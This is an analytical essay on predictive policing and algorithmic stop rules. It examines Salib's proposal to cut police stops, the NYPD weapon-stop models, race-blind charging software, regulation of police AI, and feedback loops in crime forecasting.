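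Two economists, Coviello and Persico (2013), disputed the finding of bias in *An Economic Analysis of Black-White Disparities in NYPD's Stop and Frisk Program*. They concluded that New York officers were not biased against Black people relative to white people, because stops of white people were less productive than stops of Black people. Goel and colleagues studied only weapon stops and counted a stop as successful only if it found a weapon, so the disagreement may partly reflect what each study treats as a productive stop. Whether or not officers were biased, a large share of weapon stops had almost no chance of finding a weapon, and those stops could be removed without proving why officers made them.

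Removing the weakest stops would also change who is stopped. Black people made up 61% of those stopped in the test stops, but 44% in the most promising tenth of those stops.

### A rule officers could use in the street

Officers can't add up thousands of weights in their heads, so Goel and colleagues reduced the model to a short sum. An officer would give three points for a suspicious object, one for the sights and sounds of criminal activity, and one for a suspicious bulge, then compare the total with a threshold for the area. With a threshold of three, a suspicious object would be enough for a stop, but a bulge and the sounds of a crime would not. Vague reasons such as "furtive movements" would earn no points. The rule would recover half of the weapons with 8% of the stops, compared with 6% for the full model, but unlike the full model it doesn't use the person's race.

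The thresholds were higher in high-crime areas with mostly minority residents, because officers there had made so many fruitless stops. In many other places, including much of lower Manhattan, the threshold was zero, so officers would continue as before. The researchers also expected the rule to need regular updating as officers changed their behaviour.

The records have gaps that affect both the model and the rule. Across all types of stop, officers frisked only 56% of people, so some stops counted as failures may have involved a weapon nobody found. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* avoids this problem by using only people whom officers frisked, but its results then apply only to them. A model can also perform well overall but badly for some groups. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for how machine-learning models perform on unfamiliar data, includes a weapon model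 built on the same New York records. In early experiments, that model performed less well for Black people and for people stopped in the Bronx. Goel and colleagues did not find this problem in their own model, but a police force would need to check for it before using any version.

### How Salib gets from 42% to 88%

The study shows that police could have made 42% fewer stops and still found 90% of the weapons. Salib wants to cut stops further without finding fewer weapons, so he includes people whom the police never stopped.

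Salib keeps the 6% of stops most likely to find a weapon, which produce half of the weapons. He then assumes that the algorithm could identify an equal number of people elsewhere in the city who are just as likely to have one, and that stopping them would produce the other half. Police would make 12% as many stops as before, a cut of 88%. He calculates that the cut would fall to 82% or 76% if weapons were two or three times as hard to find among the new people.

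In the table below, police originally made 100,000 stops and found 3,000 weapons. They keep the best 6,000 stops, which yield 1,500 weapons, and must find the other 1,500 among people they previously left alone. The first three rows give Salib's figures, and the last two extend them.

| Hit rate among the new people | New stops needed | Total stops | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, as good as the best existing stops | 6,000 | 12,000 | 88% |
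| 12.5%, twice as hard | 12,000 | 18,000 | 82% |
| 8.3%, three times as hard | 18,000 | 24,000 | 76% |
| 3%, the police's existing average | 50,000 | 56,000 | 44% |
| 1.6% | 94,000 | 100,000 | none |

If the hit rate among the new people fell below about 1.6%, this plan would need more stops than the police made before.

Salib expects a high rate because he thinks officers choose people almost at random with respect to risk, and because police stop only about 1% of Americans on the street each year. Neither reason is strong for New York. Goel and colleagues suggest that even a 1% chance of a weapon may be ten or more times the rate in the general population. If so, officers who found weapons in 3% of stops were choosing much better than chance, even though they were bad at telling strong cases from weak ones among the people they stopped. Salib's 1% stop rate is a national figure. New York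 police made around 600,000 stops in 2011, in a city of about eight million people, and concentrated them in violent neighbourhoods, so they may already have stopped many of the people the model would choose.

A more basic problem is that the model depends on circumstances, such as a suspicious object or bulge, that officers recorded only for people they had stopped. To score anyone else, an officer would have to watch them and decide what looked suspicious, which is the judgement the algorithm is supposed to improve. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* adds that the people in the stop records don't represent the city's population, because patrol levels and stop practices varied between precincts.

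Under Goel and colleagues' rule, an officer first decides in the usual way whether to stop someone and only then checks the score, so the rule can cancel stops but never start one. They call the officer's initial decision critical, because a model trained on stops that happened may not work for the wider population. Salib's version would lead to new stops, and each would still need reasonable suspicion under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people from unreasonable searches. He argues that a high probability should be enough to meet that standard. Other legal scholars think the police should also have to explain the suspicion.

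The best-supported estimate is a 42% cut in weapon stops with 10% fewer weapons found. Salib calls 42% a bare minimum and says police could make up the 10% by becoming 11% more efficient at choosing whom to stop. That gain is modest, but it again relies on finding armed people outside the existing records.

New York soon made a cut as large as Salib's highest estimate without using an algorithm. Courts had criticised the city's stops, and a new mayor, Bill de Blasio, opposed them. Police made 3,985 weapon stops in the last four months of 2013, down 88% from 33,683 in the same months of 2012. The hit rate rose from 3% to 11%. Goel and colleagues estimated that it would have reached 17% if officers had made the same number of stops but used the model's highest-ranked ones.

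These rates mean that officers found roughly 1,000 weapons in the last months of 2012 and 440 in the same months of 2013. Court rulings and politics were enough to remove most of the stops. The model could have helped officers find about 680 weapons instead of 440 in the stops that remained, still fewer than in 2012.

Salib's promise also concerns crime, while the New York study counts weapons. Police may use stops to show their presence or gather information, and people may leave weapons at home if they expect to be searched. Goel and colleagues reply that it is fair to judge the stops by the reason officers gave, a suspected weapon, and that an effective tactic can still be illegal. This answers the legal question well, but only a trial or a comparison between areas could settle whether crime would stay level if police dropped the weakest stops.

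### Traffic stops and patrols

Traffic stops affect far more people than street stops. In a 2015 survey that Salib cites, 8.6% of Americans over 16 had been stopped while driving in the past year, compared with 1% who had been stopped in the street. Speeding is the most common reason officers give. Salib proposes installing enough speed cameras to make human enforcement unnecessary, and then banning it. Image recognition could identify faults such as illegally tinted windows, and other systems could detect dangerous or drunk driving.

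Speed cameras are proven technology, but nobody has tested the claim that automation could replace nearly all traffic stops. Salib infers it from separate systems that each handle part of traffic enforcement. He acknowledges that cameras could punish many more people than officers do, because they would catch every speeding driver who passed. To limit this, he suggests warning first-time offenders or switching the cameras on at random. Drivers would avoid a roadside encounter with an armed officer, though many would still be fined.

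He acknowledges that his estimates for patrols are more speculative. No study has simulated how few patrols a city could have without more crime. His lower estimate draws on a trial in Los Angeles and Kent, in England, in which the places an algorithm chose had about twice as much crime as those police analysts chose. Officers could therefore patrol a random half of the algorithm's places and cover as much crime as before. This would halve the patrols sent to high-risk spots, which may occupy only a small part of the city. It would not by itself clear police from half of the city's blocks, although the article's introduction describes the result that way.

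The higher estimate is a cut of 83% to 92%. It starts from the premise that police now patrol 60% of a city's area each day and are close to 30% of crimes when they happen. Studies of Chicago and Baton Rouge suggest that police could cover the same share of crime by patrolling a well-chosen 10% or 5% of the city, which is 17% or 8% of the area they are presumed to patrol now. But the 60% and 30% are Salib's own assumptions. If police currently patrolled only 20% of the city, the same method would give a cut of 50% to 75%.

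These percentages refer to area, and patrolling a smaller area doesn't necessarily mean using fewer officers. A force could send everyone to the remaining 5% of the city, where residents would see much more of the police. Forecasting where crime will happen is also easier than showing that a patrol would prevent it.

### Bias-impact: counting the people harmed

Critics usually ask whether an algorithm treats racial groups equally, and the answer depends on the definition of equality. Predictive parity means that a given score reflects the same actual risk in every group, while error-rate parity means that innocent people in every group face the same chance of a harmful mistake. An algorithm can't normally satisfy both if the groups have different underlying rates of crime. Salib prefers to compare an algorithm with the people it would replace, because it can be less biased than they are by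 several definitions without fully satisfying any of them.

He also proposes a new measure, bias-impact, which is the percentage fall in the number of people who suffer a harm because of their race:

B = [(A₁ − F₁) − (A₂ − F₂)] / (A₁ − F₁)

A is the number of people in the disadvantaged group who suffer the harm, and F is the number who would suffer it under a fair policy. The small 1 and 2 stand for the old and new policies. Salib's example is an imaginary country where 12% of the population is Black. He treats imprisonment as fair if Black people make up the same share of prisoners as of the population.

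| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| All prisoners | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Black prisoners (A) | 330,000 (33%) | 40,000 (40%) |
| Fair number (F) | 120,000 | 12,000 |
| Imprisoned because of race (A − F) | 210,000 | 28,000 |

The new policy reduces the number of people imprisoned because of their race by 182,000, so bias-impact is (210,000 − 28,000) / 210,000, or 87%. By the usual measure, the policy is more biased, because the Black share of prisoners has risen from 33% to 40%. Salib defends bias-impact with the example of a Black girl whom a good school turns away. She is wronged by being turned away, whatever the effect on the school's racial balance.

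The example is persuasive about the size of the benefit, but its measure leaves out how Black people's risk of prison compares with white people's. In Salib's figures, the number of white prisoners falls from 300,000 to 30,000, a larger percentage fall than for Black prisoners. If white people are 60% of the population, as he assumes, a Black person's risk of prison rises from 5.5 to about 6.7 times a white person's. Salib accepts that unequal shares can matter in themselves, partly because they signal whom a society values.

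For people who give equality great weight, he offers his Super Difference Principle, a stricter version of a rule from the philosopher John Rawls. A policy passes if it leaves the worst-off people better off than any practicable alternative and gives the largest benefit to the group that was previously worst off. His imaginary policy benefits Black people more, lowering their risk of prison by 0.81 percentage points, compared with 0.15 for white people.

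A police force could score well on bias-impact without choosing whom to stop any more fairly. If it halved its stops at random and the racial shares stayed the same, bias-impact would be 50%, even though officers were as prejudiced as before. The measure is useful for showing how many people a cut has spared, but it shouldn't replace a check on how officers choose the people they still stop.

The result can also depend on Salib's higher estimates. He calculates that if the bias in street stops doubled while the number of stops fell by 90%, bias-impact would still be about 80% lower. If stops fell by only 42%, his minimum estimate, the same doubling would leave about 18% more Black people stopped because of their race than before. Such a doubling is unlikely, since removing the weakest stops in New York would have lowered the Black share of people stopped.

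In New York, the least useful stops fell heavily on Black people, so cutting those stops first would help them most. But cutting patrols on a city's lowest-risk blocks first could do little for the most heavily policed residents, because those blocks may be mostly white and well-off, and police already make few stops there.

### Do arrests produce more arrests?

Salib's other argument about race concerns the long run. Critics say that algorithms reinforce structural inequality because each disadvantage leads to another. In Salib's model, these disadvantages keep growing only if *R*, the average number of further arrests that each arrest causes, is above one. He thinks a large enough cut in policing would bring *R* below one for every group.

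Salib uses a hypothetical example about job loss in *Abolition by Algorithm*. Members of a Black community are arrested an average of once while they hold a job, and members of a white community 0.5 times. Workers lose their jobs only after two arrests, since an employer may forgive one, and unemployment then leads to crime and more arrests. Salib concludes that *R* is below one in both communities, and that arrests in both would fall to the same minimum despite the difference in policing.

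The example assumes that everyone has the average number of arrests. If arrests were spread randomly, an average of one would mean that about 26% of workers had at least two, while an average of 0.5 would mean about 9%. Black workers would therefore be almost three times as likely to lose their jobs, even though police arrested them only twice as often.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that earlier arrests are the only cause of later ones. Poverty, discrimination and decisions about where to patrol also produce arrests. If these outside causes lead to *b* arrests a year, and each arrest leads to *R* more the following year, the yearly total settles at *b*/(1 − *R*) when *R* is below one. A neighbourhood where *b* is 100 and *R* is 0.8 would settle at 500 arrests a year, and one where *b* is 50 and *R* is 0.5 would settle at 100. That gap would remain unless *b* or *R* changed.

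Salib partly concedes this. He allows in a footnote that outside forces may set a different minimum for each group, and he expects racism to keep pushing up the policing of minorities. He has no measured value of *R* for any community. The model still gives a reason to reduce policing, because fewer needless stops would probably lower both *b* and *R*. But it doesn't show that lower levels alone would bring racial equality.

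### Could the police take over the plan?

A police force could instead use the technology to make as many stops as before but aim them better and seize more weapons, or use the forecasts to justify extra patrols. Salib responds to this fear of co-option by arguing that better predictions leave room for a bargain between people who want less punishment and people who want less crime.

Salib takes his figures from a study of parole in New York, where the board released 20% of eligible prisoners, and 33% of those were rearrested within three years. An algorithm could have released 80% with no increase in crime, or released as many as the board did and reduced the rearrest rate to 10%. Salib imagines the two sides settling somewhere between, perhaps with 50% less imprisonment and 30% less crime among those released. These are illustrations, and he has no comparable figures for police stops. He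 expects the bargain to favour less policing in Democratic-leaning cities.

Some abolitionists would still reject Salib's plan. He describes it as a "non-reformist reform", one that moves towards abolition by taking power from the police. *Reforms for Radicals?* sets out an abolitionist framework for radical reform, and its first test is that a change should shrink the system. Fewer stops would shrink what police do, but Salib's rules for designing a policy don't require fewer officers or a smaller budget. He tells lawmakers to aim for the largest possible reduction, give the algorithm's directions real force and use the best model available.

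*Reforming Abolition* argues that "non-reformist reform" is as elusive a term as "abolition", and that relying on it leads people to reject legitimate changes that would help those who are suffering now. The legal scholar Youngjae Lee has written about the dispute between scholars who want abolitionists to welcome AI and critics who expect it to produce biased surveillance and imprisonment. Lee warns that abolitionists who treat reformers as agents of oppression may lose allies while governments are still deciding how criminal justice should use AI. This gives abolitionists a reason to join the bargaining over AI, but no assurance that the police would keep their side of a deal.

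A bargain over stops would be easy to undo, because a new police chief could lower the threshold after a rise in shootings, using the same software and data. Salib wants the algorithm's directions to have "bite", since judges in Virginia and Kentucky and police in Chicago often ignored the ones they were given. Binding directions would prevent officers from departing from the policy, but the department could still change it. To make the reduction last, a city could cap the total number of stops by law, so that raising the cap would need a public vote.

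Somebody would also have to check the number of stops. A 2013 federal court ruling requires New York police to publish detailed data on every stop, according to the Community Service Society's *Criminalizing Poverty*. The society, an anti-poverty group, says police have kept targeting Black and Latino residents since the years of mass stops. The published data also omit stops that officers don't record, and Goel and colleagues thought there might be many of these.

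Officers could get around the three-point rule more simply by reporting a suspicious object whenever they wanted to stop someone. They fill in the form afterwards, and earlier research found that they tend to follow "scripts of suspicion" in doing so. An auditor could detect widespread false reports, because the hit rate for suspicious objects would fall, but would then need the power to act.

Courts might provide that power, but they mostly judge one stop at a time. Goel, Perelman and Shroff argue that judges should treat stops as a programme and become more comfortable with statistical evidence of discrimination. A judge may accept an officer's explanation for one fruitless frisk, but the same explanation is harder to accept after 140 frisks that produced one knife.

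## The case for improving and regulating police tools

Gradualists expect cities to go on having police. They think tools that are tested, limited and reviewed by outsiders could do better than officers' unaided judgement, which they regard as often biased and hard to audit. They also think much of police reform depends on collecting and reading reports, and that software could do more of this work. For example, before a judge can compare 140 frisks, someone has to collect and read 140 reports.

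Chohlas-Wood, a former director of analytics at the New York Police Department, argues that reforms stall partly because they impose "information burdens". Staff have to look more closely at what happens and weigh alternatives, on top of their ordinary work. New York could hire more people to do this, but it is short of money. His examples include the continuing problems with street stops and the city's likely failure to close the Rikers Island jails by next year's legal deadline. The argument fits the stops better, because a supervisor may have more stop reports than time to read them. Closing a jail also takes money and political agreement, which Chohlas-Wood accepts is true of reform in general.

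There is good evidence that statistical forecasts can outperform unaided judgement. In *Data Analytics and Algorithmic Bias in Policing*, a briefing for a British security think tank, Babuta and Oswald cite reviews in which the forecasts consistently did better under controlled conditions, including at judging offenders' risk. But a forecast that is accurate for a group can be very uncertain for any one person in it, and rare crimes are especially hard to predict. Babuta and Oswald also concede the critics' point that trying to fix biased data may distract from the question of whether police should use a tool at all.

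The R Street Institute puts predictive policing in its "adopt with caution" category. It finds the best results among the most open methods, such as risk terrain modelling and focused deterrence, in which police warn high-risk people directly and offer them social services. By contrast, PredPol's successor, Geolitica, made about 23,600 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, that almost never matched reported crimes. Openness may not explain the difference, because the successful programmes also did more than send patrols. The institute wants safeguards in place before police use a tool, including independent bias audits, written criteria for flagging people and places, and limits on how long police keep the data.

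### Hiding race from prosecutors

One of the best-tested gradualist tools is for prosecutors, who rely heavily on police reports when deciding whether to charge someone. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes a pilot in a large American district attorney's office. Software hid any mention of race, hair and eye colour, locations, and names, including officers' names. A prosecutor read the masked report and recorded a provisional decision, then saw the full file and made a final one, explaining any change in writing.

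To test the masking, the researchers asked an expert to estimate how likely it was that each case involved a Black person. They measured how often a case that did involve a Black person received a higher estimate than one that didn't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The expert scored 0.70, while a model given only the alleged offences scored 0.63, so the masked reports revealed little more about race than the offences did. Masking didn't substantially change charging rates. The researchers had found little sign of bias in that office beforehand, so there may have been little for the tool to correct.

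In 2022 California passed a law requiring all its prosecutors to make their first charging decision from a masked report. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested bc2, a newer tool they had developed that masks reports with a language model. Prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. Of 1,067 police reports sampled from across the country, only 3.3% still contained something that California requires prosecutors to hide after bc2 had masked them. An early version had missed at least one item in 30% of reports, but that figure included locations, which the law doesn't cover. Corrections reduced it to 6.7%, although the researchers measured the improvement on the same reports they had used to find the faults.

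They also checked whether the law requires enough information to be hidden. Using a separate set of 1,445 reports, they fitted models to predict whether the arrested person was white, and scored the models within each county on the same scale as before.

| Information available to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| The full report | 0.821 |
| What remains after the masking California requires | 0.702 |
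| What remains after bc2's wider masking | 0.627 |
| Only basic facts, such as the alleged offence | 0.529 |

Prosecutors must know the basic facts, so the lowest practical score is 0.529. California's rule leaves the score 0.173 above that minimum. bc2 also hides locations, hairstyles and eye colour, which removes 0.075 of the excess, or about 43%. These scores assume that the masking works perfectly, so an office could comply fully with the law and its prosecutors could still make a fair guess at race.

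This supports the gradualists' claim that tools are easier to audit than people. Researchers could run thousands of reports through the software, find a weakness in the law and propose a specific change, which they couldn't do with a prosecutor's private impressions.

It remains unclear whether masking makes charging decisions fairer. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a randomised trial, also called *Blind Justice*, with a planned 49,000 cases at five sites, to test whether masking narrows the gap in charging rates between Black or Hispanic people and everyone else. They also planned to check whether prosecutors charge more people overall because they feel less sympathy when names and neighbourhoods are hidden. By September 2026 the trial had finished, but Walia and colleagues did not give its results.

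Even a good result would not change the arrest itself. The officer who wrote the report usually knew the person's race, and masking could make a biased arrest look neutral to the prosecutor. The pilot also hid officers' names, so prosecutors couldn't consider an officer's record of bad arrests until they saw the full file.

### What the rules can compel

Britain relies mainly on guidance. Its best-known checklist, ALGO-CARE, grew out of a tool that Durham police used to help decide which suspects could join a programme to reduce reoffending instead of going to court. *Written evidence*, which Oswald and Urwin submitted to Parliament in 2017, sets out the checklist's eight headings: advisory, lawful, granularity, ownership, challengeable, accuracy, responsible and explainable. Under "advisory", a police force asks whether officers can still overrule the tool. Under "ownership", it checks whether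 it has the right to inspect and change the code, and whether the supplier must provide an expert witness.

Some of the questions are hard to answer. Suppose an officer rates a suspect high risk and the tool rates the same suspect low risk. If the police always act on the higher rating and the suspect goes to prison, nobody can find out which rating was right.

According to Knowledge Hub's *ALGOCARE*, national police bodies endorsed ALGO-CARE, and a September 2021 review found it still current. Police chiefs have urged forces to use it, but it includes no penalty for forces that don't.

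The College of Policing's *Introduction* (2025) to its national guidance on data-driven technology is also mostly advisory. It tells senior leaders to arrange oversight by "ethics committees or other suitable advisory structures", and recommends publishing details of particularly high-risk projects "where appropriate". It doesn't cover covert uses. Privacy International, a campaign group, objects that police should already have been following the laws the guidance describes, but that their existing use of technology suggests they weren't.

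In June 2026 the government launched PoliceAI, a national centre with £75 million over three years to develop, test and spread AI tools across England and Wales (*Launch of PoliceAI*, 2026). The centre is also due to publish a register of the tools police use, which would fill a serious gap. But it is funded by the Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, and is supposed both to promote the tools and to assure the public that they are sound. This invites the charge of ethics-washing. Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls instead for an independent regulator, compulsory testing and a ban on systems found to be unsafe or discriminatory. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology on 25 November (*New inquiry*, 2026).

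The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and since February 2025 its Article 5 has banned AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The ban also doesn't generally cover maps that forecast where crime will happen, because they assess places rather than people.

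A system like Operation LASER would be a borderline case under the Article 5 ban. Its point scores look like profiling, but officers also chose names themselves, so a police force could argue that the list fell outside the ban. Companies that break Article 5 face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities. The Act permits many other police systems but classes them as high-risk, which brings duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were set to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

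The United States has no equivalent national law, and state rules tend to cover one use at a time. Several companies sell software that drafts police reports, including Axon's Draft One, which works from body-camera audio. A 2025 Utah law requires such reports to carry a disclaimer and officers to certify that the reports are accurate. California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, goes further by requiring police to disclose the use of AI, keep the first draft for as long as the final report, and record which footage the software used. A defence lawyer who obtains the draft can see what the officer changed. Neither state bans the software or requires an outside test of its accuracy.

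Binding rules don't guarantee compliance. Walia and colleagues asked California's 58 counties about race-blind charging in early 2025, shortly after it became compulsory. Five said they weren't complying, and seven didn't reply.

State rules may not last. Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes a federal framework that calls for overriding state AI laws and relies on existing institutions to manage the risks, such as judges excluding unreliable evidence and police vetting their suppliers. The article says this is not what happens in practice, and that good guidelines are necessary but not enough.

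Cities and courts can end a programme. The R Street Institute notes that Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol began, banned predictive policing in 2020. In 2024 the Pasco County sheriff's office settled a lawsuit over its visits to "prolific offenders". The office paid four residents $105,000, admitted violating residents' constitutional rights, and agreed never to run such a programme again. The settlement constrained the office, but it came 13 years after the programme began.

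### An ethics committee without a veto

The West Midlands, the region around Birmingham, has the best-documented police data ethics committee in Britain. The committee advises the chief constable and the police and crime commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, *Ethics Committee Terms of Reference*, 2019). *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) examined the committee's first five years, using its documents and 26 interviews. The study was not independent, because Marion Oswald has chaired the committee from the start and helped to write ALGO-CARE.

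The committee did help to stop one tool, a national model called Most Serious Violence. Its developers said it could predict with 54% accuracy that a named person would commit a gun or knife offence within two years. The committee repeatedly told them that this wasn't good enough. The developers later found an error in the code, and the true figure was much lower. According to a police interviewee, they shelved the model partly because of the committee's objections. Without those objections, police might have started visiting people at home before anyone found the error.

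It also changed a model that forecasts whether known offenders will commit seriously harmful crimes. The force removed records of stops and searches that had found nothing, and a police interviewee said that this did not make the model less accurate. The committee has not settled whether the model should use information about suspects who have not been charged. Police analysts proposed this in 2022, and in June 2024 some members still feared that it would greatly increase the number of people marked as high risk.

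The force's data analysts dropped one project themselves in July 2020, and the minutes published by the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2020) record that no advice was needed. Not every abandoned project is therefore evidence of the committee's influence. In another case, the developers of a model for finding victims and perpetrators of modern slavery said there were "no plans" to share its results with immigration authorities, and the committee objected that this was not a commitment.

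Its successor, the *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25*, describes further changes. After the panel raised concerns about a chatbot for non-emergency calls, the force made it tell callers that they weren't speaking to a person and let them reach a human instead. The panel also sent a stalking-risk model back for more work because the model might wrongly flag or miss many people.

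The same report shows why critics suspect such bodies of lending the police respectability. It names ten organisations whose publications featured the panel favourably, and it cites praise from the 2024 study without mentioning that the panel's chair had led the study. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition would see the panel as a typical "surveillance bureaucracy". The study was less flattering than the annual report suggests. Oswald and colleagues found no public record of whether the police had followed each recommendation, and one committee member couldn't tell whether the work made a difference or was "tick-box compliance".

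Advice can have more influence than its formal status suggests. One police interviewee complained that finished tools went unused while staff waited for permission that the committee had no power to give. But advice has no influence when senior officers don't act on a warning. On 17 September 2025, a panel member asked whether officers would be trained to use Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant. According to The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, an assistant chief constable replied that a policy already covered its use and that training everyone would be very expensive.

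Within weeks, the force used Copilot while preparing an intelligence report on fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The report mentioned a match that never took place, and it helped to justify banning the fans from a game in Birmingham. The chief constable apologised for wrongly telling MPs that the police hadn't used AI, and he retired. The JC reported that his temporary replacement suspended Copilot and promised training. The panel had asked a good question, but it couldn't make training a condition of using the software.

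Even so, the model is spreading. In November 2026 Cambridgeshire announced its own panel of independent experts (Elworthy, 2026, *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI*). The British government plans to abolish police and crime commissioners in 2028, so the West Midlands panel will need a new host.

### The resignations at Axon

Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. In 2019 the board advised Axon not to put face recognition on its body cameras, and Axon agreed. This was a product decision, which went further than the usual statement of principles.

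In spring 2022 Axon asked the board about a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would use only where the drones might let them avoid firing a gun. The board voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. This plan was much broader than the trial, and Axon had not put it through the board's normal review. Nine members resigned in June, announcing their departure the day after Axon paused the project. They included Barry Friedman, head of the Policing Project, which the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had criticised for taking Axon's money.

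The public outcry and the resignations achieved what the vote had not. But members can resign only once, and then they no longer see the company's plans. The earlier success didn't last either. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition.

### Telling a real constraint from a show

These cases suggest five tests for any body or rule that is supposed to control police technology:

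- **Power to refuse.** Somebody outside the project must be able to stop it, even when police leaders want to go ahead.
- **Published reasons.** The public should be able to read the advice, the reply and what the police then did.
- **Independent funding.** A body that relies on the police or a supplier for its budget has a reason to avoid offending them.
- **A stated harm to be reduced.** "Ethical use" is too vague to check. The race-blind charging trial, by contrast, measures a gap in charging rates, so it can fail.
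- **An end date.** Permission should lapse unless the police show that the tool still works. The West Midlands reoffending model shows why: its precision, the share of people flagged as high risk who go on to commit a serious offence, fell sharply in 2021, and analysts had to rebuild it.

The end date should apply to the permission, not to a restriction such as Axon's decision on face recognition. Neither the West Midlands panel nor Axon's former board does well on these tests.

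| Test | West Midlands panel | Axon's board, 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse | No; the chief constable or commissioner decides | No; Axon announced the drones after an 8–4 vote against a smaller trial |
| Published reasons | Partly; it publishes minutes, but not a full record of what police did with its advice | Partly; it published some reports, and members explained their resignations |
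| Independent funding | No; the commissioner's office runs it, and it has no budget of its own | No; Axon funded its work |
| Stated harm | No; its remit is ethical issues in general | No; it advised on ethics in general |
| End date | No; it can ask to see a tool again, but permission doesn't lapse | No |

Both bodies still changed products, so a committee with a poor score can still be useful and its members may be sincere, but its success depends on whether the people in charge choose to listen. The West Midlands force could improve its score without waiting for Parliament by publishing a reply to every recommendation and switching off any predictive model that the panel hasn't reviewed in the past two years.

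## Do predictive tools change who is stopped and arrested?

Predictive policing could change whom police stop and arrest by changing where officers spend their time. Critics expect the software to send officers back to the neighbourhoods they already police most heavily. Simulations show how this can happen when the software learns from offences that officers discover themselves, but there is less evidence from the field, and the two field studies described here did not count stops. In Los Angeles, officers made about twice as many arrests in places an algorithm chose as in places crime analysts chose, with no clear change in the racial mix. In another American city, sending officers to predicted places seems to have reduced serious crime but widened the racial gap in some kinds of arrest.

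### How the feedback loop works

In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's algorithm on drug crimes that police had recorded in Oakland, California. They compared its forecasts with a simulated population of likely drug users, based on public-health surveys. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, a summary from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, traces this to police records, which over-represent heavily patrolled places.

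*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with a mathematical model that represents police records as an urn of balls in two colours, one for each district. Each day an officer draws a ball at random to decide which district to patrol, then puts it back. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The officer therefore patrols a district more often when it has more balls, which tends to add more balls of its colour.

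Suppose two districts, Northside and Southside, have the same amount of crime. Police have patrolled Northside more, so their records show 60 crimes there and 40 in Southside. They have 100 patrols a week, and every ten patrols find one crime, wherever they go. If police divide the patrols in proportion to the records, 60 patrols find six crimes in Northside and 40 find four in Southside. The records now show 66 and 44, still a 60/40 split. Police could continue this way for years without learning that the two districts have equal crime.

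If police instead send every patrol to the district with more records, they discover ten crimes a week in Northside and none in Southside. But if the software uses only crimes that residents report, and they report five a week in each district, the old imbalance fades.

| How new records arise | Northside's share of records at the start | After 10 weeks | After 50 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police discoveries, with patrols divided in proportion to records | 60% | 60% | 60% |
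| Police discoveries, with every patrol in the district with more records | 60% | 80% | 93% |
| Public reports | 60% | 55% | 52% |

These are average results, and chance can make the loop worse. A few chance discoveries in one district attract more patrols, which then discover more crime there. In Ensign and colleagues' model, if the records start with one crime in each of two equal districts, every long-run split of patrols is equally likely, including one that sends almost all of them to Southside.

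When crime rates differ between districts, the feedback loop exaggerates the difference. If a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in one district and 11% in a second, a model that learns only from discoveries eventually sends every patrol to the second district.

Most forecasting systems use a mixture of discoveries and public reports. Let *a* be the crime rate in one district, *b* the rate in the other, and *w* the weight that the model gives to discoveries. Rearranging the result that Ensign and colleagues derive, the share of patrols going to the district with rate *a* settles at the value of *x* for which:

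x = [w·x·a + (1 − w)·a] / [w·(x·a + (1 − x)·b) + (1 − w)·(a + b)]

The formula divides the number of new records from that district by the number from both. Discoveries depend on *x* because officers find crimes only where they go, whereas reports come in regardless of where officers are. The table below applies the formula to two pairs of districts.

| Weight on police discoveries | Share of patrols to the higher-crime district, rates of 10% and 11% | Share of patrols to the higher-crime district, rates of 10% and 20% |
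|---|---|---|
| None (the correct share) | 52% | 67% |
| Half | 54% | 73% |
| 90% | 62% | 91% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Giving modest weight to discoveries therefore does limited damage if residents' reports reflect the true crime rate everywhere, but that is a generous assumption. If the same number of crimes occur in Northside and Southside, but residents report six a week in Northside and four in Southside, the records will stay split 60% to 40% even without a feedback loop.

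Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discoveries from heavily patrolled places. If 90% of patrols go to Northside, the police would discard 90% of their discoveries there and 10% of those in Southside. In simulations with the Oakland data, this moved PredPol's forecasts close to the underlying crime rates, although the forecasts remained noisy.

The correction requires reliable records of where officers went. It also assumes that officers are equally likely to notice and record an offence in each district. If they search people more readily in Northside, they will find more offences per hour of patrol, and the corrected figures will overstate crime there relative to other districts.

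### When heavy policing could correct itself

Salib counters in *Abolition by Algorithm* that police can be expected to make fewer new detections in areas they already over-police. If officers have already found most of the crime they can find in Northside, extra patrols there will detect little more, and the software should start directing more patrols to Southside.

This can work in the example above. Suppose 60 patrols in Northside now discover 11 crimes, because different patrols keep coming across the same crimes, while 40 in Southside discover nine. Northside has 60% of the patrols but only 55% of the new records, so its share of patrols falls the following week. The same happens if patrols deter people from committing crimes in Northside.

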